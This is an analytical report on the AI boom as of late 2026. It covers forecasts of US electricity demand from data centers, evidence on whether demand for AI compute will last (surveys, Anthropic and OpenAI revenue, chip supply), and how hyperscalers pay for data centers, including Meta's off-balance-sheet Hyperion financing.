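The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, publishes a monthly forecast, the *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, which runs through the following year. The latest edition (2026) came out on November 10. The agency expects US electricity use to rise from 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to 吳's *AI數據中心需求飆升 美國電力消費估2027年再創新高* (2026). For later years it offers only scenarios, which are "not a set of predictions", according to the foreword to its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026).

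The table compares these totals with the data center growth implied by the laboratory's main forecast. The national increase for 2025 uses the IEA's 2.1 percent growth rate, and the data center figure for 2027 assumes steady growth between the laboratory's values for 2026 and 2028.

| Year | US electricity use | Increase | Increase from data centers | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,216 TWh | 87 TWh | 42 TWh | 49% |
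| 2026 | 4,306 TWh | 90 TWh | 68 TWh | 75% |
| 2027 | 4,370 TWh | 64 TWh | 72 TWh | 113% |

Data centers accounted for half of the growth in US power demand in 2025, according to both the laboratory's chip count and the IEA. Electricity use in the commercial sector, which includes data centers, shops and offices, rose 2.9 percent that year, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). That increase is also about 42 TWh, which matches the chip count if shops and offices used about as much electricity as before.

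The share is already 75 percent for 2026, but the two forecasts behind it are hard to reconcile. In October, the EIA forecast that commercial use would grow by 3.7 percent in 2026 and 2.8 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata. Those increases are about 56 and 44 TWh for the whole sector, less than the laboratory expects data centers alone to add. Together, the forecasts imply that data center demand will grow by more than total US demand in 2027. That is possible only if other use falls, but the EIA expects industrial use to rise by 2.7 percent that year.

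Either chips are taking longer to reach working data centers than the laboratory assumes, or the EIA is too cautious. A little evidence supports the second explanation. In September the agency expected commercial sales to grow by only 3.3 percent in 2026 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*), which means it raised that estimate within a month. Sales figures also exclude the electricity that a campus generates for itself.

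NERC's total is much harder to defend. If the EIA is right about 2027, US electricity use would have to grow by 8 percent a year for the three years after that to reach 5,500 TWh in 2030.

### Is 75 percent an outlier?

The new share covers a longer period than McKinsey's 2024 estimate and uses a higher data center forecast. A rough calculation shows how much of the rise these two changes explain. McKinsey's 2024 forecast of more than 80 GW in 2030 implied that data centers would add about 9 GW a year. For this to be 30 to 40 percent of all growth, all other demand had to grow by 14 to 21 GW a year. The next two rows keep that other growth constant and use the July 2026 data center forecast.

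| Forecast | Data centers (GW a year) | Everything else (GW a year) | Data center share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 forecast, to 2030 | 9 | 14–21 | 30–40% |
| 2026 forecast, to 2030 | 17 | 14–21 | 44–55% |
| 2026 forecast, to 2035 | 22 | 14–21 | 51–62% |
| What a 75 percent share requires | 22 | 7 | 75% |

Newer data and a longer period explain a little over half of the rise. For the rest, McKinsey must have either cut its expectations for factories, vehicles and buildings by at least half or changed what it counts, though it mentions neither.

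A lower forecast for other demand would be reasonable. Electricity use outside data centers grew by about 44 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects it to grow by about 42 TWh a year through 2030. McKinsey's "almost 30 GW" of data centers a year would add about 131 TWh a year at the 50 percent average use that Smith and colleagues assume. Adding 44 TWh for everything else brings total growth to 175 TWh, with data centers accounting for 75 percent. McKinsey may have calculated its share differently, but the figure is consistent with its own construction forecast and with recent growth in other electricity use.

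The problem with the forecast is its total growth of 175 TWh a year, which would be nearly twice the 2026 increase in US electricity use of about 90 TWh. Between 1960 and 2007, a period of fast growth, US generation rose by an average of 72 TWh a year, according to the Climate Leadership Council. The most data center capacity ever connected to the US grid in one year is 7.1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware. McKinsey expects about four times that every year.

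If data centers added half as much electricity use as McKinsey's figures imply, they would still cause 60 percent of the growth, rather than 75 percent. Data centers will therefore probably cause more than half of the growth in yearly electricity use through 2035, unless electricity use by factories or vehicles grows much faster than it does now. The share would reach 75 percent only if construction is on the scale McKinsey forecasts. The evidence is weaker if McKinsey means peak demand, because these comparisons all use yearly energy.

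BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 has risen about two and a half times in 15 months, and EPRI's range for 2030 is about 60 percent higher than in 2024. S&P raised its projection by more than a third between October and April, according to Tom's Hardware. These revisions seem to support the higher figure, but BloombergNEF and EPRI both count projects, so a surge of proposals raises both forecasts at once, whether or not developers complete them.

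Forecasts that rely less on proposals have changed less. The laboratory's new forecast for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the range it published in December 2024, and its revised estimate of use in 2024 is at the low end of its earlier estimate. The IEA forecast about 430 TWh for 2030 in early 2025, and its newer growth figures imply roughly 445 TWh if the laboratory's estimate for 2025 is right. In June the EIA expected the country to use 4,271 TWh in 2026, according to TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026), and by November it had raised that forecast by less than 1 percent.

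The revisions are good evidence that developers want to build far more than they did two years ago, but not that data centers are using more electricity than forecasters expected. Most of the projects behind BloombergNEF's latest increase won't draw power for several years, so electricity statistics can't yet confirm or refute it.

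## Will demand for AI compute last?

At the end of 2026, customers want more AI compute than the industry can supply, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. There is much less evidence about demand in the 2030s. AI developers have promised to buy compute for years ahead, but much of their revenue comes from customers who pay only for what they use and could spend less next month.

### What companies told McKinsey

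McKinsey's case for lasting demand begins with its 2025 survey on AI use. According to PPC Land, 1,993 people in 105 countries answered it between June 25 and July 29. Eighty-eight percent said their organization regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. About a third said their organization was scaling AI, meaning it had moved past trials and was spreading the technology through the company, and only 7 percent said AI was fully scaled. Most of the 39 percent who reported an effect on operating profit put it below 5 percent, according to Silicon Canals.

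McKinsey's finding that 71 percent of organizations had negative outcomes is compatible with the 39 percent figure, because a company can profit from AI and still have bad experiences with it. If the two figures cover the same organizations, at least 10 percent of them had both results. A negative outcome could be anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to an abandoned project, so the 71 percent is a poor guide to whether companies will stop paying for AI.

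Innovation is the only benefit McKinsey cites that a majority of respondents reported, at 64 percent. A company can feel more innovative without earning more or needing more compute.

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) repeated the survey for McKinsey in May and June 2026 and reported the results in *The state of AI in 2026*. They weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy to adjust for differences in response rates.

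| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,993 | 1,719 |
| Scaling AI, among organizations that use it | 38% | 44% |
| Some effect on operating profit | 39% | 37% |
| At least 5% of operating profit, and "significant" value | about 6% | about 6% |

(The 38 percent for 2025 matches McKinsey's "one-third", which counts organizations that don't use AI as well.)

A repeated survey is reasonably good at showing whether AI use is spreading. It is much worse at measuring profit, because few companies can separate AI's effect from the year's other changes. Of the 2026 respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44 percent were top executives, and some of them probably approved the spending they were judging. The survey also can't measure demand for compute, because a small firm with a few chatbot subscriptions and a bank that runs millions of requests a day can each supply one answer.

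Respondents' plans deserve even more caution. Sixty percent expect their organizations to spend more on AI over the next year. But in 2025, 32 percent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and only 14 percent later reported that it had.

Companies have kept buying AI even though the share reporting an effect on profit hasn't grown. One explanation is that they are paying for it with money from other technology budgets. In the 2026 survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product because coding agents let it build the same thing itself. This kind of AI spending can grow for some time without raising profits, but software budgets limit it.

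### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence of demand than a survey because customers have to spend money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Most of this came from customers who pay by the token, the fragment of text or other data that a model processes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

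Anthropic's revenue covers the computing it buys. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the quarter, so customers paid about $1.70 for every dollar of that spending. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $567 million after its other costs, which included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

Growth is slowing, however. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but the increase also shrank in dollars, from almost $7 billion to about $5.4 billion. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million, which explains less than half of that decline.

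OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The poor reception of OpenAI's newest model is part of the reason, and Anthropic, Google and Amazon are competing for the same customers. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Google still needs roughly as much compute, so lost market share would be weak evidence about total demand.

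A more worrying explanation, from Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, is that existing customers haven't raised their spending. OpenAI replied that it is growing rapidly and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. That doubling came before the two flat months, so it doesn't refute the report.

Annualized revenue is a loose measure. A company usually takes its revenue for a month or a quarter and scales it up to a full year. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines subscription revenue with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

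Anthropic's revenue figures roughly agree. Its annualized revenue was $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and four times its second-quarter revenue is $46.4 billion. But Anthropic reports some sales gross, which inflates its revenue compared with companies that report them net. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $80.

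### How firm are the orders?

McKinsey expects durable growth partly because of signed contracts. Cloud companies report these as an order backlog, the amount customers have agreed to pay for services they haven't yet received. Some of the largest orders come from AI developers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. An earlier draft of its prospectus, cited in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026), listed at least $518 billion of spending over the coming decade involving six partners, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

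Anthropic's own customers haven't made similar commitments. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls its revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". A large backlog therefore reflects what AI developers expect to sell, and it protects a cloud company only as long as those developers can pay.

The customer base is at least broadening. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but 21 percent in the third quarter. Customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much, a net revenue retention of about 900 percent. That growth can reverse, because customers who can increase their use without a new contract can usually cut it just as easily.

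High short-term rental prices show that chips are scarce now. Anthropic says in its prospectus that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals, and it attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to this difference. If chips were idle across the industry, their owners would compete to rent them out and the short-term price would fall.

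The same price gap is weaker evidence about later years. In oil or grain markets, a higher price for immediate delivery than for later delivery often means that traders expect a shortage to ease. The gap is harder to interpret for compute, because suppliers may simply charge more for flexibility, as a hotel charges more per night than a landlord does. Anthropic may also have signed some of its long-term deals when compute was cheaper.

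### More chips don't prove more sales

The supply of compute is growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

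In November, Epoch AI estimated that capacity to run AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 presumably comes from chips better suited to agents' work, such as those with faster memory.

A chip sale shows that the buyer expects demand, but the buyer still needs a building with power, work for the chip to do and a customer who will pay for that work. Suppose a company buys 100,000 chips. It uses 40,000 for research and training, 20,000 for its free service and 30,000 for paying customers, while the other 10,000 wait for a grid connection. Buying another 100,000 would raise world supply by that amount, but paid use would rise only if more customers appeared.

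Customers don't pay directly for some of the fastest-growing uses of AI. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. Google generates many of its tokens for search summaries, which are free to users. Either use may be worth its cost, through faster research or more advertising, but we can't tell that from a count of chips or tokens.

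AI developers' revenue is also an incomplete measure of demand. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top AI labs, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales exclude any revenue earned from that compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) examines who uses AI compute, and separates research, training and inference at five of the largest developers.

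A dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, then as a rough estimate, spending on chips must grow nearly 70 percent a year after inflation (2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.68). Revenue from AI services doesn't have to grow this fast every year, but buyers can't indefinitely increase their spending on chips faster than the income from those chips grows.

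### Cheaper tasks, more tasks

Better hardware and software steadily reduce the compute that each task needs. Much of the saving comes from keeping chips busy. A model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole request at once, at a speed limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. It then writes the reply one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the model's data from memory for each token, so its arithmetic units spend much of this stage waiting.

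Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes several ways to use that idle time. If a rack of chips serves hundreds of people at once, it can fetch the data once for all of them. It can also start processing new requests while it writes replies to earlier ones. Speculative decoding uses a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large model to check them all in one pass, which raises output by 60 to 100 percent. The same hardware then answers more requests, so each one probably uses less electricity.

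The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Demand for compute would have collapsed if people had kept asking for the same things, but they moved to better models and longer tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens of replies a second when each request contains 8,000 tokens. With requests of 128,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily reach, the same chips could produce only 500 million. Each token of the reply therefore takes 40 times as much capacity with the longer request, an increase far larger than the saving from speculative decoding.

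Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound, and its size determines whether total demand rises or falls. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day at 10 cents each and draws 1 megawatt, and then its cost and price per task halve.

| Growth in use | Customers' daily spending | Power, if each task needs half the energy | Power, if each task needs as much energy as before |
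|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $100,000 | 1 MW | 1 MW |
| 1.5 times | $75,000 | 0.75 MW | 1.5 MW |
| 2 times | $100,000 | 1 MW | 2 MW |
| 3 times | $150,000 | 1.5 MW | 3 MW |

If more efficient chips cause the price cut, use has to double to keep spending and power demand where they were. The last column shows a different case, in which chips or electricity become cheaper but no more efficient, or a price war forces the service to accept a lower margin. If use then grows only 1.5 times, the service needs 50 percent more power and brings in 25 percent less revenue. Its data centers would be full, but their owners might still not recover their costs, so heavy use doesn't rule out overbuilding.

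The published figures are indirect evidence of how customers respond to price. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the McKinsey survey, says the price of a token has fallen, but the number of tokens companies use has risen faster. Their total bills have therefore gone up, as in the bottom row of the table. But models also improved over the same period, and some of the growth in use would have happened at the old price.

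Anthropic's results illustrate the problem. Without its price cuts and discounts, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the cuts and discounts lowered the average price by about 3 percent. Leaving them out, revenue was 51 percent higher than in the second quarter. A 3 percent price cut can't explain that much growth, so nearly all of it must have come from other causes, such as better models and new customers.

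The McKinsey survey hints more directly that price matters. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's AI use. Among the 92 respondents who reported the largest benefits from AI, costs limited the use of coding agents about three times as often as among other respondents. Heavy users of coding agents would probably buy more if prices fell. The other four-fifths of organizations have other reasons for not using more AI, so a lower price may not change their behavior.

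### From shortage to glut

Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy writer, accepts that data centers are scarce today but argues that a glut will follow. In his view, companies are investing more in AI data centers than customers will support, as investors once did with railroads and internet networks. Each investor seeks the highest return, and together they build too much. Prices then collapse, and because AI construction is so large, the rest of the economy suffers. MacCarthy thinks US policymakers have no tools to prevent this, though they can protect electricity customers from some of the cost.

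This sequence is plausible because a large data center takes roughly two years to build. In a shortage, developers see high prices and start building, but none can know how much capacity the others will have finished by the time its own project opens. Projects that start in late 2026 will open around the end of 2028, whatever demand is like then.

Faster efficiency gains would strengthen the case that big tech is overbuilding. OpenMined's *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved* argues that forecasts of demand for AI chips mix real computing needs with waste that engineers are learning to remove. For example, the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained GPT-2, an early language model, for only $20 in 2024. This is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume future users will each need as many chips as users do today. But the argument leaves out the extra demand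 that efficiency creates, which has so far outweighed the savings.

The figures that MacCarthy cites don't point to a glut before 2029. Morgan Stanley expects worldwide demand for new data center capacity to exceed the capacity that opens by 5 GW in 2027 (56 GW against 51 GW) and by 18 GW in 2028 (86 GW against 68 GW). Texas and New York have halted construction of new AI data centers, which would make an eventual glut smaller. MacCarthy could still be right about later years, when projects started during the shortage begin to open.

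Epoch AI makes the best-supported case that demand will last. It estimated in May that the world's capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token use was growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would overtake supply, prices for the most capable models would rise, and ordinary users would shift to smaller ones. Anthropic had already lowered its customers' usage limits at peak hours.

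This argument depends much more on growth rates than on a measured shortage. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, which seems to include both request and reply tokens. If there are eight request tokens for each reply token, providers produce about 560 million reply tokens a second, or 3 percent of the 20 billion that the Blackwell chips could produce. Even if every request had 128,000 tokens, the total would use only 8 percent of the chips' capacity for requests of that length.

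The real margin is much smaller. Epoch AI's calculation assumes a mid-sized model, but the leading developers' best models are probably larger, and companies use many of the chips for research and training. It also treats demand as steady, although it varies by hour. At Epoch AI's growth rates, the calculated surplus would take more than three years to disappear, so the shortage that Anthropic is paying for today must come mostly from factors the calculation leaves out.

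The gap between the growth rates may also be closing. Epoch AI's November estimate for agents is a 4.6-fold rise in capacity in a year, faster than the 3.4-fold growth it assumed in May. Anthropic's revenue would grow at almost the same rate, 4.7-fold in a year, if it kept rising by 47 percent a quarter. Its token sales must be growing faster than that because its prices are falling, but OpenAI's revenue is flat. Token use can't grow tenfold a year for long, because after three years it would be a thousand times as high.

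A shortage through 2027 therefore looks likely, but neither side has good evidence about 2030. The outcome depends on whether customers find enough valuable work for AI as it gets cheaper. If most new uses are worth little to them, token counts could keep rising while revenue falls short of what the data centers cost.

### What would change first

If demand for AI compute weakens, short-term prices should fall first, because buyers can stop renting within months. If short-term prices fell to the level of multi-year deals, the shortage would be over. Prices well below that level would be a sign of a glut. Weaker demand would probably also lead AI developers to relax their limits on peak-hour use, though they could do the same after a large new data center opened.

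Customers' spending would change at about the same time. Spending by existing customers is more informative than total revenue, because revenue from new customers can offset their cutbacks. OpenAI's two flat months are an early warning, but they would be evidence about the whole market only if the same thing happened at Anthropic and Google. Falling token prices are harder to interpret, because they are healthy if the cost of serving a token falls just as fast but a bad sign if developers are sacrificing margins to keep chips busy.

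Order backlogs would react later, when AI developers start to delay or renegotiate their commitments. Until then, a backlog can keep growing while end customers cut back. Chip sales are also slow to respond, because buyers order well in advance and a half-built data center will usually open anyway.

Share prices move faster than any of these, but for many reasons at once. On December 4, CoreWeave fell 12 percent and Nvidia 8 percent as investors were reacting to the news about OpenAI's revenue, but Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before.

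## Can the builders afford it?

The hyperscalers can probably keep paying for data centers through 2027, but no longer out of their own cash flow. McKinsey says they raised capital spending by about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026 while keeping strong margins and cash flow. Third-quarter results, published three months after McKinsey's article, mostly support the claim about margins but contradict the one about cash flow.

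McKinsey's average growth rate of 50 percent a year is plausible. At that rate, spending grows fivefold in four years, so the four biggest hyperscalers' plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 implies that they spent about $144 billion in 2022. They spent about $250 billion in 2024, judging by Fitzgerald's calculation that spending in the latest quarter equals 84 percent of that year's total. On these figures, growth averaged 32 percent a year from 2022 to 2024 and would average 71 percent from 2024 to 2026, a sharp acceleration that can't be seen in McKinsey's average.

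### Profitable companies, short of cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in after its running costs but before investment. Free cash flow is what remains after capital spending. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will together make more than $800 billion in capital investments in 2026, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

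The table combines Fitzgerald's spending totals with figures from Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business news report on the third-quarter results.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | –$33.5bn | 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | –$9.1bn | 103% |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +$18.6bn | 48% |
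| Meta | $34.9bn | –$2.1bn | – |

Together the four companies were about $26 billion short in the quarter. Over the 12 months to September, they had $62 billion of combined free cash flow, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Because that total is still positive, company results don't yet confirm Van Nieuwerburgh's full-year projection. The projection looks likely to come true, though, because it includes Oracle and because spending should rise again in the fourth quarter, when Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion to meet its annual plan. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations*, already describes the five largest technology companies as spending more than their operations can cover.

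One-off items affected some of the quarter's figures. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and bought inventory for the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Microsoft had a surplus partly because late deliveries by outside suppliers kept its spending about $5 billion below plan. But the squeeze should outlast these items. The credit rating agency S&P expects six companies (the five above and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029, according to Yicai.

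A company can report excellent profits while spending heavily on equipment, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. If a company pays $6 billion for servers that it expects to last six years, it spends the cash at once but deducts only $1 billion a year from its profit. Amazon (2026) reported its highest operating margin ever, 13.9 percent, in the same quarter that its free cash flow over 12 months fell to minus $42.4 billion. Its operating cash flow grew 29 percent over the year, while its purchases of property and equipment grew 82 percent.

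Margins will come under pressure later, as depreciation on these purchases grows. Meta (2026) reported that its operating margin had fallen from 40 to 20 percent in a year. Most of that drop came from a $9.9 billion legal charge. Without the charge, the margin would have been about 35 percent, still well below the previous year's.

None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Amazon's cloud division made $17.8 billion of operating profit on $46 billion of revenue. Neoclouds and developers are in a weaker position because they have no advertising or retail business to support them, and McKinsey warns that some are expanding with high debt or negative cash flow.

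Building at the rate McKinsey forecasts would require outside money. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt, adding almost 30 GW a year would cost about $1.2 trillion a year. That is 50% more than the spending that is about to exceed the operating cash flow of five of the world's richest companies.

### How Meta keeps a data center off its balance sheet

One way to raise outside money is to let someone else own the data center. The March draft of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper describes how Meta did this with the first 2 GW or so of Hyperion, its largest campus:

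1. Meta owned the whole project at first. It sold 80 percent to Blue Owl, a private credit firm (an investment firm that lends outside the banking system), for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint venture, named Beignet, borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025. The project costs about $30 billion, so debt covers roughly 90 percent of it.
3. Separate legal entities hold the project, so that a bankruptcy elsewhere in the owners' businesses shouldn't pull it in.
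4. Meta will be the only tenant. It has agreed to five successive four-year leases, from 2029 until the bonds mature in 2049, and the rent will support the debt.
5. At each renewal Meta can give up one or more parts of the campus. The owner then offers that part for sale, and Meta must make up the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum.

Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the guaranteed minimum is $18 billion and the best offer is $10 billion. (Both numbers are invented.) Meta would pay the $8 billion difference. The owners would lose whatever part of their roughly $3 billion stake the guarantee didn't cover. Bondholders would lose money mainly if Meta couldn't pay, which helps explain why S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta.

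So Meta keeps most of the risk that it won't need the building, but it avoids reporting the debt. Under US accounting rules, Meta currently shows neither the later leases nor the guarantee on its balance sheet, even though it will have to honor one or the other. The debt yields 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Meta will pay the extra interest through its rent, and Van Nieuwerburgh estimates it at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts this cost because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and might pay less for the shares of a company with a lot of buildings and debt.

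The $30 billion apparently doesn't include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the buildings and power connections for 2 GW would cost about $26 billion, and the computing equipment another $56 billion. He finds that hyperscalers usually buy the equipment with their own money and borrow from outside lenders for the buildings. Debt may therefore look modest relative to the whole project's cost, even though it is often 70 to 80 percent of the building's value.

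Moody's, another rating agency, counted about $970 billion of hyperscaler lease commitments, $660 billion of it off their balance sheets. It also says that capital spending understates investment because companies lease so much, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody’s AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031. That is more than six years of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. Purchase agreements make up $924 billion of the commitments and cover energy and inventory as well as computing capacity, so Alphabet will recover some of the money by selling what it buys.

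Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers' additional computing needs to require $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors supplying more than half, including about $800 billion of private credit. According to Columbia Business School, pension funds, infrastructure investors and property trusts increasingly hold claims on data center buildings. Spreading the investment more widely makes a single default easier to absorb, but makes it harder to tell who would lose money in a downturn. Lenders who plan to sell their loans may also check borrowers less carefully.

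### What one gigawatt has to earn

Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion for a 1 GW campus consists of about $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for buildings and $2 billion for power connections. The owner has to recover each part before it wears out or becomes obsolete, and investors want a return while they wait. As with a mortgage, one equal yearly payment can cover both:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

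Here r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years. The calculation below sets r at 8 percent, somewhat above Hyperion's borrowing cost because owners take more risk than lenders. Equipment lasts five years, and buildings and power connections last 20. Electricity for a steady 1 GW load costs about $0.7 billion a year at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour.

| Case | Computing equipment | Buildings and power connection | Electricity | Total a year |
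|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment lasts 5 years | $7.0bn | $1.3bn | $0.7bn | $9.0bn |
| Equipment lasts 6 years | $6.1bn | $1.3bn | $0.7bn | $8.1bn |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $10.9bn | $1.3bn | $0.7bn | $12.9bn |
| 5 years, 12% cost of capital | $7.8bn | $1.7bn | $0.7bn | $10.2bn |

The campus has to bring in about $9 billion a year, not counting the cost of staff, maintenance and taxes. Across roughly 420,000 GPUs, that comes to $2.45 per GPU for every hour of the year. If customers rent the chips only 70 percent of the time, the owner needs about $3.50 for each rented hour, about the same as if the chips lasted only three years.

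Electricity is only 8 percent of the total. Doubling its price would cost the owner $0.7 billion a year, the same amount as leaving a finished, fully equipped campus idle for one month.

How long the chips last matters most, and nobody knows yet. A chip may work for longer than the six years Alphabet's accountants assume and still be worth replacing before six years are up. An owner who can't get a bigger grid connection can sell more compute only by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt.

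The equal payments in the table are also optimistic for the owner, because an old chip would have to earn as much as a new one. If rents fell in line with the 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, an existing chip would earn about a third less each year. To break even over five years, the owner would then need $12.6 billion from the equipment in the first year instead of $7 billion, and total revenue that year would have to be about $14.6 billion. The current shortage has kept rents from falling that way, but anyone who buys chips now is betting that it will continue for a few more years.

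The base case requires about $1.65 trillion a year for the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh expects US developers to complete by 2032. The cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet now bring in about $440 billion a year at their third-quarter rates. Cloud revenue doesn't have to cover the whole amount, because some of the new capacity will make money by improving advertising and search, as most of Meta's does.

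In a similar analysis, the consulting firm Bain & Company's *Global Technology Report 2025* estimated that the industry would need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to support $500 billion in yearly capital spending. Even if US companies moved their whole budget for in-house computing to the cloud, and put everything AI saved them in sales, marketing, customer support and research toward data centers, the industry would still be about $800 billion short by Bain's estimate. For the spending to pay off, AI has to create new products and revenue as well as cut costs.

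The four biggest hyperscalers plan to spend nearly 50% more on capital projects in 2026 than Bain expected the industry to spend in 2030. At Bain's ratio of $4 of revenue for every $1 of capital spending, they would need $2.9 trillion in annual revenue to support that. Companies always spend ahead of their revenue during an expansion, so they don't need that much today, but they would eventually if they kept spending at this rate.

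### A contract is as good as the customer

McKinsey's argument that signed contracts make growth durable holds only while the customers can pay, which depends on who they are and where their money comes from.

The tenant of a leased data center is often a hyperscaler with a high credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit ratings and, according to Van Nieuwerburgh, couldn't finance projects of this size on their own, so they rent from hyperscalers. If an AI developer fails, the owner's rent is still safe because the hyperscaler owes it, but the hyperscaler is left with a long lease and no customer. It would probably move the remaining work into buildings it owns and give up leased ones as soon as its contracts allowed.

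Contracts are even weaker evidence when the seller has financed the buyer. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which signs a five-year, $50 billion contract with the cloud company and uses the investment to pay for the first year. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and a $40 billion backlog. But it has received only its own money back and a stake in the developer, and it has used up computing capacity. The remaining $40 billion depends on customers the developer hasn't found yet.

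Amazon has this kind of relationship with Anthropic. It owns a stake in the company, rents it computing capacity and sells its models to other companies through Bedrock, an AWS service. Anthropic's success raises Amazon's profit by increasing both the value of that stake and Amazon's cloud revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on its Anthropic investments, equal to more than half of its operating income. A year later, Amazon's operating income rose by $10.7 billion, but its net income fell, mainly because it recorded no such gain.

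Anthropic's sales already cover its current computing bill, so this case is less circular than it may sound. But its commitments of about $895 billion depend on sales it hasn't made. If those sales disappoint, Amazon could lose cloud revenue and the value of its stake in Anthropic at the same time.

Some big customers are also competitors or suppliers. Amazon's latest list of new AWS agreements includes Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and OpenAI. A company short of capacity has good reason to rent from a rival, but adding up the industry's contracts counts some demand twice, once when OpenAI or Meta signs with a cloud company and again when that company leases a building to fulfill the order.

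### Autumn 2026

Investors became less patient in October. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported negative free cash flow, and a week later Alphabet's fell 12.6 percent, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading as investors worried about the cash it was burning, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

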